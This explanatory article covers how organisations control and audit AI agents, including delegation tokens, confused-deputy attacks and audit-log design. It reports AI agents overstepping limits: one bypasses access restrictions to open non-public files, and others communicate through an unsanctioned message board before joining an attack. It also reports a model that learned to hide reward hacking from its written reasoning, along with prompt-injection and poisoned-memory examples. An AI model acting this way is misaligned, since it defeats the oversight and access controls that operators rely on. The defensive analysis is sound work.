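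The joint guidance recommends that operators bar agents from changing their own privileges and from delegating without approval. The rule ends with the condition "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains", which could apply to both prohibitions. The ban on agents changing their own privileges is better read as absolute, because an agent that can extend its own rights can presumably extend the timer too.

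The operator can easily stop an agent from expanding its own permissions directly by withholding permission to edit the agent's role. Indirect routes are harder to find. An agent that manages accounts could create a second account with more rights than its own. Two agents that can edit each other's roles could promote each other. The maintenance agent has a less obvious route, because it can replace software on any machine in its group. If that group includes the machine that runs the policy decision point, the agent can alter the program that authorizes its actions. The company should patch that machine, and the one that issues certificates, without using this agent.

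### Delegation and impersonation in the log

Dana has gone home by 22:10, but the restart of web-03 is still Dana's job in some sense. The company's systems can represent this by delegation, where the agent acts for Dana but remains identifiable as itself, or by impersonation, where it acts under Dana's identity.

OAuth token exchange, a procedure for trading one token for another, supports both impersonation and delegation. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin et al.), the IETF standard that defines the procedure, describes an impersonator as indistinguishable from the person it impersonates, within the rights that the token covers. If an agent impersonated Dana, the server's log would contain an entry such as "dana restarted web-03 at 22:10". With delegation, the entry would be "ops/restart-agent restarted web-03 for dana at 22:10".

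The first entry is false and could harm Dana. If the restart corrupts a database, an investigator will begin by asking Dana about a command that Dana never typed. Dana could also blame an agent for a command that Dana did type, and the investigator could not tell from the log whether that was true.

Impersonation can be reasonable, since some older systems recognise only human users and the standard allows the operator to limit an impersonation token in scope or time, or to a single use. These limits reduce what the agent can do under Dana's name, but the log still contains only her name. The server that issued the token may have recorded which agent requested it, so an investigator could sometimes identify the agent by combining the two logs, if the company kept both.

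### Dana's job as a token

In token exchange, a central authorisation server checks the tokens it receives and issues new ones. The maintenance agent's software sends the server a subject token, which represents Dana, and an actor token, which represents the agent. It also specifies which service and rights it is requesting. The actor token is optional under the standard, but without one the result can only be impersonation.

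The authorisation server checks that both tokens are valid and that this agent may act for Dana. Dana's token can settle the latter with a field called "may_act", which lists who is eligible. If everything is in order, the server may issue a token like this one, simplified here and with the expiry time in readable form:

```json
{
  "iss": "auth.company.example",
  "aud": "server-management",
  "sub": "dana",
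  "scope": "inspect install restart",
  "exp": "22:30",
  "act": { "sub": "ops/maintenance-agent" }
}
```

The top-level "sub" field identifies the subject, Dana, and the "act" field identifies the actor. The "iss" field identifies the issuer, "aud" identifies the service that should accept the token, and "scope" lists the rights. The authorisation server signs the whole token, so the agent cannot add a right or remove its own name without invalidating the signature.

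When the sub-agent takes over the restarts, it performs an exchange of its own. Its subject token comes from the maintenance agent, and its actor token identifies the sub-agent. The new token contains one "act" field inside another:

```json
{
  "iss": "auth.company.example",
  "aud": "server-management",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "restart",
  "exp": "22:20",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ops/restart-agent",
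    "act": { "sub": "ops/maintenance-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. The chain lists only names. Jones and colleagues exclude expiry times and similar details from the "act" field, so an investigator who wants to know when the maintenance agent handed over the job, or what rights it had, must consult the authorisation server's records. The number of entries can also exceed the number of agents, because an agent that exchanges its own token a second time, perhaps to use another service, may appear twice.

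If the maintenance agent hands over the same token it uses with the servers, and possession is enough to use that token, the sub-agent can skip the exchange and install software with it. The maintenance agent should instead hand over a token that only the authorisation server will accept, like the subject token in one of the standard's worked examples.

Dana is not there to authorise a new token if the maintenance agent's token expires before the sub-agent makes its exchange. The exchange then fails and the servers do not restart. The standard allows the authorisation server to issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new tokens, when work must continue after the user has left. This lets the job continue, but a thief who steals the refresh token can use it for longer.

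### What the standard does with earlier actors

Under the standard, the recipient of a token must base its access decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only", so a server may not refuse a restart because it distrusts one of them, though it might reasonably want to.

Suppose the security team discovers at 22:12 that the maintenance agent has read poisoned patch notes, and suspends it. The sub-agent is not suspended, and its token is valid until 22:20. Under the standard, web-03 is not allowed to refuse the restart just because the suspended agent appears in the nested field.

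Cancelling the maintenance agent's own token may not help either. Under the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, an exchange is a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. An operator can build a system that passes cancellations down the chain, but the standard doesn't require one. Without it, the security team has to suspend the sub-agent separately or wait until 22:20.

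The rule has some merit. Servers would need information about every agent in the company to evaluate a long chain, and two servers might reach different decisions about the same chain. The authorisation server is better placed to evaluate it, since it has information about both parties at each exchange and can refuse to let an untrusted agent pass on its rights. After the exchange, protection depends mostly on short token lifetimes. One example token in the standard lasts 60 seconds, and another lasts an hour.

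### Narrowing rights at each hop

Each handover should give the next agent the same rights or fewer. If R₀ is the set of rights that Dana holds, R₁ the set in the maintenance agent's token and R₂ the set in the sub-agent's token, the rule is R₂ ⊆ R₁ ⊆ R₀. In the example, each right is a permission to perform one action on one machine.

| Holder | Actions | Machines | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | inspect, install, restart, edit-accounts, edit-logging | 40 | 200 |
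| Maintenance agent | inspect, install, restart | 12 | 36 |
| Sub-agent | restart | 4 | 4 |

Suppose an attacker redirects the sub-agent, and it requests both "restart" and "edit-accounts". The authorisation server must compare the request with the maintenance agent's token, from the previous hop, and refuse "edit-accounts" because that token does not include it. A server that checked only the token's subject would grant both, because the subject is Dana, who may edit accounts.

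A reliable way to enforce the rule is to give each agent only the rights that the previous token, the new request and the agent's role in the registry all include. Whatever the agent requests, it can't receive a right that is missing from the previous token.

Under this rule, the maintenance agent must hold the right to restart servers in order to pass it on, even if the company wants only the sub-agent to use it. The decision point can stop the maintenance agent from using that right by accepting restart commands only from agents in the restart role. Without such restrictions, an agent that coordinates many sub-agents could use every right that any of them needs, which would make it the best target for an attacker.

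Token exchange allows an authorisation server to narrow a token's scope but does not require it to. RFC 8693 (Jones et al.) suggests limiting scope to reduce abuse of delegated rights, and leaves the details to each deployment. A server could therefore follow the standard and still issue a token that is broader than the one it received. An operator that buys a product supporting RFC 8693 should test for this before relying on the product.

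### Carrying the details of the task

A list of scopes also describes a job imprecisely. When a token covers several actions and several services, it grants every action at every service. The maintenance agent needs to inspect and patch twelve machines but restart only four, so it needs 12 + 12 + 4 = 28 rights. The token grants 3 × 12 = 36, and the extra eight let the agent restart machines that should stay up.

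Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, replaces or supplements these short labels with a structured description. According to NIST, dissatisfaction with fixed, coarse scopes led to its creation. The sub-agent could request the following, again in simplified form:

```json
{
  "type": "server_maintenance",
  "actions": ["restart"],
  "locations": ["web-03", "web-07", "db-02", "db-05"],
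  "change_record": "CHG-2291"
}
```

The authorisation server can approve this description, narrow it or refuse it, and can put the approved version in the token. The decision point can then check that web-03 is on the list, and an investigator can look up the change record. But each company or industry has to agree on what the fields mean, because a server cannot enforce "change_record" unless it is programmed to interpret it.

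The Transaction Tokens draft describes how to pass those details along as one service calls another. At the start of a job, a dedicated service issues a short-lived signed token containing a transaction identifier, the subject and the details of the task. Services pass the token along with their calls, within an organisation or other group of systems that trust each other. An intermediate service cannot change the list of machines without invalidating the signature, and every service can log the same transaction identifier. NIST describes the aim as carrying the context of an authorisation along chains of people and agents, so that rights shrink as they pass from one to the next.

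An agent's exact actions are hard to specify in advance. Dana asked for the latest patches on a group of servers, and nobody knew which machines would need a restart until the maintenance agent had inspected them. The agent therefore has to propose the list of four itself. If an attacker has already misled the agent, the list will be wrong, and the signature will only prevent changes to that wrong list. The company can at least reject any machine outside the group Dana chose.

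### IETF work on longer chains

Several parties are trying to fill the gaps in token exchange, but their proposals are at an early stage. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and a draft whose file name includes its author's name instead of a working group's has no formal endorsement. Two such drafts from 2026 directly address delegation to agents.

McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications provide the components for delegation but no consistent way to combine them. The "act" field can look different in an ordinary access token and in a Transaction Token. There is also no agreed way to classify the actor, so a server that receives "ops/restart-agent" has to infer from the name whether the actor is a program or a person. The draft, published in April, had an expiry date of 1 November 2026.

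*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a gap in token exchange, which permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain over successive exchanges. A product could drop the maintenance agent from the chain when it issues the sub-agent's token, and the recipient might never know. The draft, written by engineers from Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and Aryaka, proposes six profiles that vary in how much of the chain they disclose and whether a recipient can verify it. Full disclosure helps investigators but can reveal a company's internal systems to an outside supplier, which is probably why there are six profiles. This version expires on 17 December 2026 unless its authors renew it.

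For now, a company that runs all its agents through one authorisation server can set and test its own rules for delegation chains. When a chain passes through several companies' servers, the companies depend on private agreements about what each server will preserve.

### The confused deputy with valid credentials

In the joint guidance's main example of a confused deputy, an organisation deploys an agent to handle procurement approvals and messages to suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the procurement agent uses, and through it modifies contracts and approves payments that an ordinary user could not.

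This attack passes the controls described so far. The agent's certificate is valid because the agent really is the procurement agent. Its token has a genuine signature and has not expired, and its role includes approving payments. If an employee started the task, the token correctly names that employee as subject and the agent as actor. The log then records the payment as a trusted agent's normal work, which, as the agencies point out, delays detection.

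All of these checks concern the agent, but the attacker sent the instruction through a compromised tool rather than impersonating the agent. Neither the certificate nor the token records where an instruction came from. The model cannot reliably identify the source either, because it receives the employee's request and the tool's output as one stream of text.

Delegation does help when the attacker is a user the system can identify. When the insider outside the IT group asks an update agent to clean up the firewall logs, the deletion succeeds if the agent acts only on its own rights. But if the agent's token names the insider as subject, the decision point can require both of them to have the right to delete logs. The request then fails because the insider lacks that right. The same approach would fix another of the agencies' examples, a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when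 it needs only those of the person asking.

This defence fails against the compromised procurement tool. The person who started the task may be an honest buyer authorised to approve payments, so comparing the buyer's rights with the agent's does not help. Checking each action against a description of the task is more useful. Suppose the buyer's token covers purchase order 4471, one named supplier and a maximum of £8,000. An instruction to pay £60,000 to a different company falls outside those limits, as does an instruction to change the supplier's bank details if the system treats that as a separate action. A fraudulent payment of £7,900 to the named supplier would still go through, as would anything the attacker inserted before the buyer approved the order.

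Dividing the work among agents reduces the damage further. The agencies recommend separate roles, such as one agent that reads and another that acts, and approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. An agent that reads suppliers' messages could then propose a payment but not make it. However, the second agent must check the proposal directly against the purchase order. If it relies on the first agent's summary, the attacker only has to make that summary convincing, and the organisation repeats the misplaced trust in the scenario.

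### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the exchange's own AI tools. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop and reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. A longer report on 3 November listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. On 20 October, the attackers had used the tool, through one engineer's computer, to compromise the machines of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets.

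The theft came nine days later. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) states that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets. But according to its more detailed timeline, the tool helped them reach the two developers' systems, and they carried out the theft itself with stolen credentials. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies responsibility.

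Binance has not publicly established what the tool was, what rights it had or under whose identity it acted. It may have been a confused deputy, an agent that the attackers tricked into misusing its privileges. It may equally have been an ordinary assistant that gave anyone at the engineer's keyboard too much access. Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the company found a problem with the permissions but doesn't show what kind. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* describes the company's account as preliminary, with some technical details withheld and an independent review to come.

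Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. The other steps needed no AI model, and one relied on an overly broad permission to deploy software. This is an outsider's interpretation of Binance's report, but it fits the published sequence of events.

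On 28 November, a Binance co-chief executive said that the company had loosened some employees' access during the year's push to adopt AI and would now restrict it to what each job requires, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push*. The article does not establish that the looser access caused the theft.

Withdrawing authority was also slow. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that Binance had to devise new procedures for revoking authorisations during the attack, and that the last unauthorised transfer took place nearly four hours after the first.

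## What an agent's audit log has to record

An agent's log has to cover more than a script's. An investigator looking into what rights Binance's AI tool had would start with the tool's logs, but would find those rights there only if someone had decided before the attack to record them.

### The six items in AU-3

Most organisations can start from AU-3, the control in NIST's SP 800-53 that sets the content of audit records. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces the current text in *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. A record must establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and the identity of the people, programs and objects involved. In its accompanying discussion, which Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* reprints, NIST suggests recording time stamps, network addresses,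 process identifiers, filenames and whether the event succeeded or failed.

One short line about the maintenance job would satisfy all six items:

`2026-11-12 22:10:04 restart web-03 from ops-01 by ops/restart-agent: success`

This log line is nearly enough for a nightly script, since an investigator can read the script to find out why it restarted the server. For an agent, the line leaves out who wanted the restart, what the agent had read, which instructions it was running under, and why the company's systems allowed the restart.

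The catalogue already allows for these details. Enhancement AU-3(1) requires whatever additional information the organisation specifies, and FedRAMP includes it in its Class C and Class D baselines. AU-2 requires the organisation to explain why the event types it chose are adequate for investigating incidents afterwards. A company can therefore add agent fields under the existing controls, but it has to choose them itself. A minor update in August 2025 to NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) added three items to the catalogue, none in the audit family.

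### A complete entry for one restart

The following entry describes the same restart with the agent fields included. It is simplified, with shortened identifiers.

```json
{
  "event": "tool_call",
  "time": "2026-11-12T22:10:04Z",
  "target": "web-03",
  "agent": "ops/restart-agent",
  "instance": "ops-01/process-48213",
  "acting_for": "dana",
  "delegation_chain": ["ops/maintenance-agent", "ops/restart-agent"],
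  "model": "supplier-model-2026-09",
  "configuration": "restart-agent 2.4.1, sha256:91c0...",
  "task": "CHG-2291",
  "trace_id": "7d2e...",
  "span_id": "c3",
  "parent_span_id": "a1",
  "inputs": [
    { "source": "ops/maintenance-agent", "type": "message",
      "received": "22:09:41", "content": "sha256:e07b..." }
  ],
  "tool": "restart_server",
  "arguments": { "server": "web-03", "wait_for_users": true },
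  "policy_decision": {
    "result": "allow", "policy": "restarts v31",
    "facts": { "window_open": true, "backup_running": false }
  },
  "approval": { "by": "priya", "at": "16:40", "covers": "CHG-2291" },
  "result": { "status": "success",
    "summary": "web-03 back online after 74 seconds" }
}
```

| Field | Question it answers | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| event, time, target | What happened, when, and to which machine? | Server management service |
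| agent, instance | Which agent acted, and which running copy of it? | Certificate and operating system |
| acting_for, delegation_chain | For whom did it act, and through which other agents? | Token |
| model, configuration | Which model, instructions and tools did it have? | Agent's software |
| task | Which job was this part of? | Token |
| trace_id, span_id, parent_span_id | Which other entries belong with this one, and which step led to it? | Every system involved |
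| inputs | What had the agent received before it acted? | Agent's software |
| tool, arguments | What exactly did it request? | Server management service |
| policy_decision | Why did the company's systems allow it? | Policy decision point |
| approval | Who approved the work, and when? | Change record system |
| result | Did the action succeed? | Server management service |

Very little of this record should come from the agent, and none of it from text the model writes. The joint guidance warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions, and an attacker who has redirected the agent would have reason to make it do so. The management service can record what it restarted regardless of what the model wrote, but only the agent's software can record which text it gave the model, so the "inputs" field is harder to check independently.

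The policy version matters because rules change. If the company tightens its restart policy the next morning, an investigator with no version number might conclude that the 22:10 decision was a mistake. In the opinion piece *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, Goli (2026), an engineer at Capital One, argues that each authorisation record should include the decision, the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. Goli also wants a separate policy layer to make and record the decision, independently of the model's reasoning.

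Priya approved change record CHG-2291 at 16:40, but the maintenance agent did not choose the four servers to restart until that evening. She approved work on a group of machines and never considered web-03 individually. The change record system should therefore keep the text the approver saw, along with the approver's name and the time of approval.

The "inputs" field contains a hash of the message from the maintenance agent, and the message itself is stored separately. For material inputs, Goli wants the log to record the source, the time of retrieval, which agent used them, and whether they influenced a decision or entered the agent's memory. Software can record nearly all of that, but not whether an input influenced a decision. It can show that a paragraph was in the model's context when it chose to restart the server, but not that the paragraph was the reason.

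In their NIST project, Booth and colleagues plan to work on the provenance of prompts and other inputs, partly so that access decisions can take it into account. They also ask how an agent could verifiably record its intent. The sample entry has no field for intent, because the model would be the only source for it.

The management service should write one record before it restarts the machine and another when it finishes, because a crash partway through would otherwise leave no trace of the request. The sample combines the two. The log should also record refusals. When the decision point refuses to let the sub-agent restart db-02 at 22:25, the entry shows why the server is still running unpatched software. Repeated refusals may also mean that the agent is trying to get around the restrictions. Goli cites an OpenAI agent that met access restrictions on an Australian government portal while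 researching spending on medicines, bypassed them and opened non-public files.

### What the joint guidance recommends

In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, as a voluntary best practice, logging agents' use of tools, with the results in a form people can read. A management service might store a restart as "operation 3 on host 8841", which an investigator cannot interpret without the right manual. It makes sense to keep the original command next to the readable version, in case the translation is wrong.

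They also recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents. In their example, several agents approve payments or update records together, and when something goes wrong, fragmented logs make it hard to find which component caused the error. For the maintenance job, a unified log would contain the message in which the maintenance agent gave the sub-agent its list of servers. If the list was wrong, the investigator would learn that the sub-agent restarted exactly the servers on it.

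A log of exchanges covers only the channels the operator knows about. Goli reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board during an evaluation in July 2026. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Operators therefore need network controls that stop agents from communicating through other channels, or at least records of the connections agents make.

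The agencies want operators to log changes to identities and privileges and to audit those changes for drift, impersonation and misconfiguration. The entry for web-03 shows that the sub-agent was allowed to restart it. A log of privilege changes would show that somebody added web-03 to the sub-agent's role two days earlier, which may be more interesting.

Their monitoring list includes user prompts, tool calls, use of memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. Memory means text that an agent saves for later tasks. Suppose the maintenance agent reads a poisoned note from a supplier in June and saves "always turn off logging before patching". In November it follows that advice, though it reads nothing suspicious then. An investigator can connect the November action to the June note only if the log records both the saving of the advice and its later retrieval.

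The agencies also recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and having agents cite sources for the key parts of a response. The retrieval record is better evidence than the citations because the agent's software can record which pages it fetched, while a model can cite a source it didn't rely on.

### Joining entries from several systems

No single system has all the information in the sample entry. The agent's software, the authorisation server, the decision point and the management service each write their own logs, and someone has to combine them. Matching entries by timestamp works badly when several agents are busy at once, or when two machines' clocks differ by a few seconds.

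Distributed tracing, which engineers developed to follow requests through large websites, solves much of this with identifiers. The agent's software creates a trace identifier when Dana starts the job and sends it with every call. Each step, called a span, also gets its own identifier and records the identifier of the step that caused it.

| Time | System | Span | Parent | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
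| 22:09:40 | Maintenance agent's software | a1 | (start of job) | Hands four servers to the sub-agent |
| 22:09:42 | Authorisation server | b2 | a1 | Issues a restart token |
| 22:10:03 | Sub-agent's software | c3 | a1 | Requests a restart of web-03 |
| 22:10:02 | Policy decision point | d4 | c3 | Allows the restart |
| 22:10:04 | Management service | e5 | c3 | Restarts web-03 |

Because the decision point's clock is slow, its approval of the restart appears to come before the sub-agent's request. The parent column still shows the correct order. An investigator can also trace the restart back to the handover, and from there to the supplier's notes that the maintenance agent had read. Enhancement AU-12(1) in SP 800-53 requires a system-wide audit trail, time-correlated to within a tolerance that the organisation chooses. FedRAMP applies this enhancement only in Class D.

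A trace identifier doesn't prove who sent it. An intruder can copy one from a genuine job, or start a new trace so that an action seems unconnected to anything else. The signed transaction identifier in a Transaction Token is harder to misuse. Tracing tools also commonly keep only a sample of traces to save money. Sampling is sensible for measuring a website's speed but unacceptable for an audit log, because the discarded traces may include the one an investigator needs.

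The audit trail can also end at a company's boundary. The agencies note that tools may operate outside the area an operator monitors. Goli reports that Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026, and that OpenAI linked its own agents to the incident on 20 July.

OpenTelemetry is the usual standard for producing and exchanging traces. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) describes it as a vendor-neutral framework with a protocol and shared naming conventions, and describes OpenInference as a set of conventions that extends these to model calls, retrieved context and tools. In 2025, OpenTelemetry still classed its own conventions for generative AI, including those for agents, as in development, so field names could change between releases. By default, they also left out the text of prompts and responses, which protects privacy but removes much of what an investigator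 needs.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and operators can often log some of that text. If the maintenance agent wrote "the supplier's notes say to turn off logging first", an investigator could find the prompt injection in minutes. The joint guidance recommends monitoring internal reasoning and flagging cases where an agent's stated intentions differ from its behaviour.

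Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model learned to mention its reward hacking less often but didn't stop doing it.

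According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model didn't mention 11.2 per cent of its shortcuts at the start of the run and 36.4 per cent by the end. Someone relying on the reasoning would have missed these. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also quotes a 61 per cent fall in the frequency of words associated with such shortcuts and a 26 per cent rise in features of the model's solutions that suggest them. If those features are a fair measure, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46.

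In a comparable run where the reasoning was not exposed to the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. But the run was small and contributed to no production model, and the figures do not measure how often Gemini 4 Argon conceals anything. The 11.2 per cent is arguably more relevant to operators, because even at the start of the run the reasoning was an incomplete account of the model's behaviour.

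Written reasoning is useful for finding leads, which investigators should confirm from the inputs and tool calls. If the reasoning doesn't mention an instruction in the patch notes, that is weak evidence that the instruction had no effect. Cheng adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and a model with that ability could presumably leave things out. Some providers also give customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the log doesn't contain the original.

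Operators can cause the same problem by using their logs for training. If a company fine-tunes its agent to avoid reasoning that its monitors flagged, the agent may behave just as badly but write about it less. Google cites the accident as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

### Whether logs identify the agent and step at fault

Researchers have tested the value of agent logs by giving language models the record of a failed job and asking what went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores. Step accuracy is the share of failures in which the method identifies the right step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps.

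Methods for identifying which agent and step caused a failure did poorly on the first benchmark. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures, mostly wrong answers to research questions, from 127 multi-agent systems. The goal was to find the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time. A different method was best at identifying the step, but it was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. On some systems the methods did worse than random guessing, and accuracy fell to almost zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

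People found the work hard too. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The methods were more useful in aggregate, correctly identifying which agent in one system caused the most failures. An operator could use that result to decide which agent to repair, but it would be of little help in assigning blame for a particular incident.

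The logs were part of the problem because they recorded what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of those failures from outputs alone. They recorded 220 new failures in more detail, including each agent's full input, its configuration and the design of the system. Accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure rose from 17 per cent with outputs alone to 30 per cent with the full record, and accuracy in identifying the responsible agent rose from 54 to 66 per cent. The inputs contributed more than any other addition, since step accuracy was 19 per cent with everything except them. Rerunning parts of the failed job to test possible causes raised step accuracy only to 33 per cent.

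*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) similarly attributes much of the difficulty to logs that record surface exchanges but not how information passed between agents. It proposes embedding traces of each agent's contribution in the text as the agent generates it.

The layout of a log also affects the results. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that turns a log into a graph of which steps influenced which, then has a second program explore the graph and check its conclusions against the log. On part of the 2025 benchmark, without the correct answers to the tasks, this raised step accuracy from 46.4 to 55.2 per cent with the same model. Structured logs also gave better results than raw transcripts. Methods have improved a great deal in the year since the original study, whose best score on the same part, also without the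 answers, was 16.6 per cent.

Zhu and Pu tested individual fields by building workflows in which a program must update one record, then inserting a valid reference to the wrong record at one of nine components. Every later step worked correctly on the wrong record until a final check failed. In the maintenance example, the agent would take a server's name from last month's inventory, and each system would then correctly restart the wrong machine.

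With the complete log, five recent models found the faulty step in 33.8 to 97.2 per cent of cases. With only the fields that map directly onto general OpenTelemetry conventions, they still detected nearly every failure but found the faulty step at most 0.5 per cent of the time. In 99 per cent of cases they picked the update to the wrong record, where the damage became visible. This is not a reason to reject OpenTelemetry, because Zhu and Pu deliberately used a conservative set of fields and operators can add their own.

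The next table gives results from a subset of 144 faults.

| Information in the log | Faulty step found, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40.3–100% |
| Everything except the content of the decision | 0% |
| Everything except where references and documents came from | 9.0–66.0% |
| Everything except tool inputs and changes of state | 81.2–100% |
| Identity, decision, origin and final check only | 86.1–100% |
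| The same four without identity | 5.6–61.8% |
| Tool activity, final check and error status only | 0% |

Tool calls, results and error messages are the easiest things to log, but no model found the origin of the fault from them alone. Some models even did better without tool activity in the log, apparently because it drew their attention to later events. Much of this follows from the test's design, since the fault lay in a decision. On 218 real failures from Chen and colleagues' collection, the same models found the decisive step in only 9.6 to 24.3 per cent of cases with full logs, and in none after Zhu and Pu removed the content.

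Simple rules may be enough for some narrower checks. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on a program that labels individual tool calls without using a model. The program agreed with a human reviewer in 24 of 27 cases, but most of the cases had no problem, and it caught only three of the six that did.

These scores are less precise than they look. In one set of tasks in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always blaming the last step is right 96 per cent of the time. A high score may therefore reflect where failures tend to occur in the data. According to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), experts can also reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure because they make different assumptions about how the agents should have done the job.

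Even the definitions of fault conflict. Suppose the maintenance agent lists the wrong server, and the sub-agent is supposed to check the list but doesn't. Zhang and colleagues would blame the maintenance agent because it made the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues would blame the sub-agent because the job was recoverable until the sub-agent missed the error. A complete log would record both mistakes but wouldn't settle which agent was at fault.

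Operators who use a model to investigate faults should also expect it to be overconfident. Zhu and Pu created pairs of faults with different origins but identical logs, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed of these logs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single culprit every time, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5 per cent of cases. Telling the models to rule out other explanations first reduced Claude's rate to zero but made no difference to the other two.

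### How large the log becomes

Logging full inputs takes far more space than logging outputs, because an agent's software typically resends the whole history of the job to the model at every step. If n calls each add a similar amount to a history that reaches T tokens (word fragments averaging about four bytes in English text), the inputs total about T × (n − 1) / 2 tokens.

One log from Zhang and colleagues' hand-built system took about 17,100 tokens to read, or about 68 kilobytes of text, and jobs on that system averaged about 29 model calls. If each call resends all the earlier messages, the inputs for such a job add up to about 239,000 tokens (17,100 × 14), or nearly a megabyte. The log can keep the same information in about 81 kilobytes by storing each message once under its hash and listing, for every call, the hashes of the messages the model received.

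The table assumes that a company's agents complete 1,000 such jobs a day, with one structured entry of 1.5 kilobytes for each call.

| What the company keeps | Per job | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Structured entries only | 44 KB | 16 GB |
| Entries, and each message once | 125 KB | 46 GB |
| Entries, and the full input and output of every call | 1.07 MB | 390 GB |

At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing even the largest of these for a year would cost less than $100. Indexing the logs for search costs more, but for jobs of this length, storage cost is not a good reason to leave out the inputs.

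Longer jobs, with ten times as many calls and ten times as much text, would take about 100 megabytes each and 36 terabytes a year if the log kept a full copy of every input, roughly 90 times as much as for the shorter jobs. Storing each message once would take about 2.5 megabytes per job. Agents that shorten their history would produce less data, but the log must then include the shortened version, since that is what the model received. Removing duplicates loses no information, so the agencies' recommendation to use storage-efficient logging is easy to follow here.

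### The case against recording everything

The best reason to record everything is that investigators don't know in advance which details they will need. One paragraph of a supplier's patch notes could explain a whole incident, yet nobody would have thought to keep it. Rerunning the agent may not recover an input missing from the log.

The privacy risk is more serious than the storage cost. An agent that reads email and support tickets will copy customers' names, complaints and perhaps medical details into its log, where many more people may be able to see them. Enhancement AU-3(3) in SP 800-53 limits personal information in audit records to elements identified in a privacy risk assessment, but none of FedRAMP's three baselines includes it. SP 800-53 also tells organisations to consult legal counsel when they record the content of users' sessions, and a complete log of an agent working for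 Dana comes close to a recording of Dana's working day.

Logging everything can also expose secrets. According to the joint guidance, agentic systems attract attackers because they gather prompts, company data and API keys in one place. A complete log gathers the same material in a second place. If the maintenance agent opens a configuration file containing a database password, the log will record it, and anyone who can read the log can use the password.

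Software can replace known kinds of secrets with keyed fingerprints before writing an entry, so an investigator can tell whether two agents used the same password without learning it. An ordinary hash is unsafe here because an attacker can hash millions of likely passwords and compare the results. Redaction must still leave much of the content in place, because the models in Zhu and Pu's tests could almost never find a fault's origin in redacted logs.

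Logging too much can also make the useful records harder to find. The agencies describe agents' logs as often repetitive, loosely structured or unnecessary for oversight. The experiments support their concern, since accuracy fell as logs grew longer and some models did better without the tool activity.

The most sensible compromise is to keep structured entries for every privileged action and store the content separately, with much tighter access. A security analyst could then see that the sub-agent restarted web-03 for Dana under policy version 31 without reading anyone's email, and request the content only if they had a question about the entry. The amount of content recorded should depend on what the agent can do. Goli argues that an agent that summarises public documents needs less telemetry than one that can move money or reach production systems.

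The company must remove secrets such as passwords before it writes a log entry, because nobody can delete them later from a log that can't be altered.

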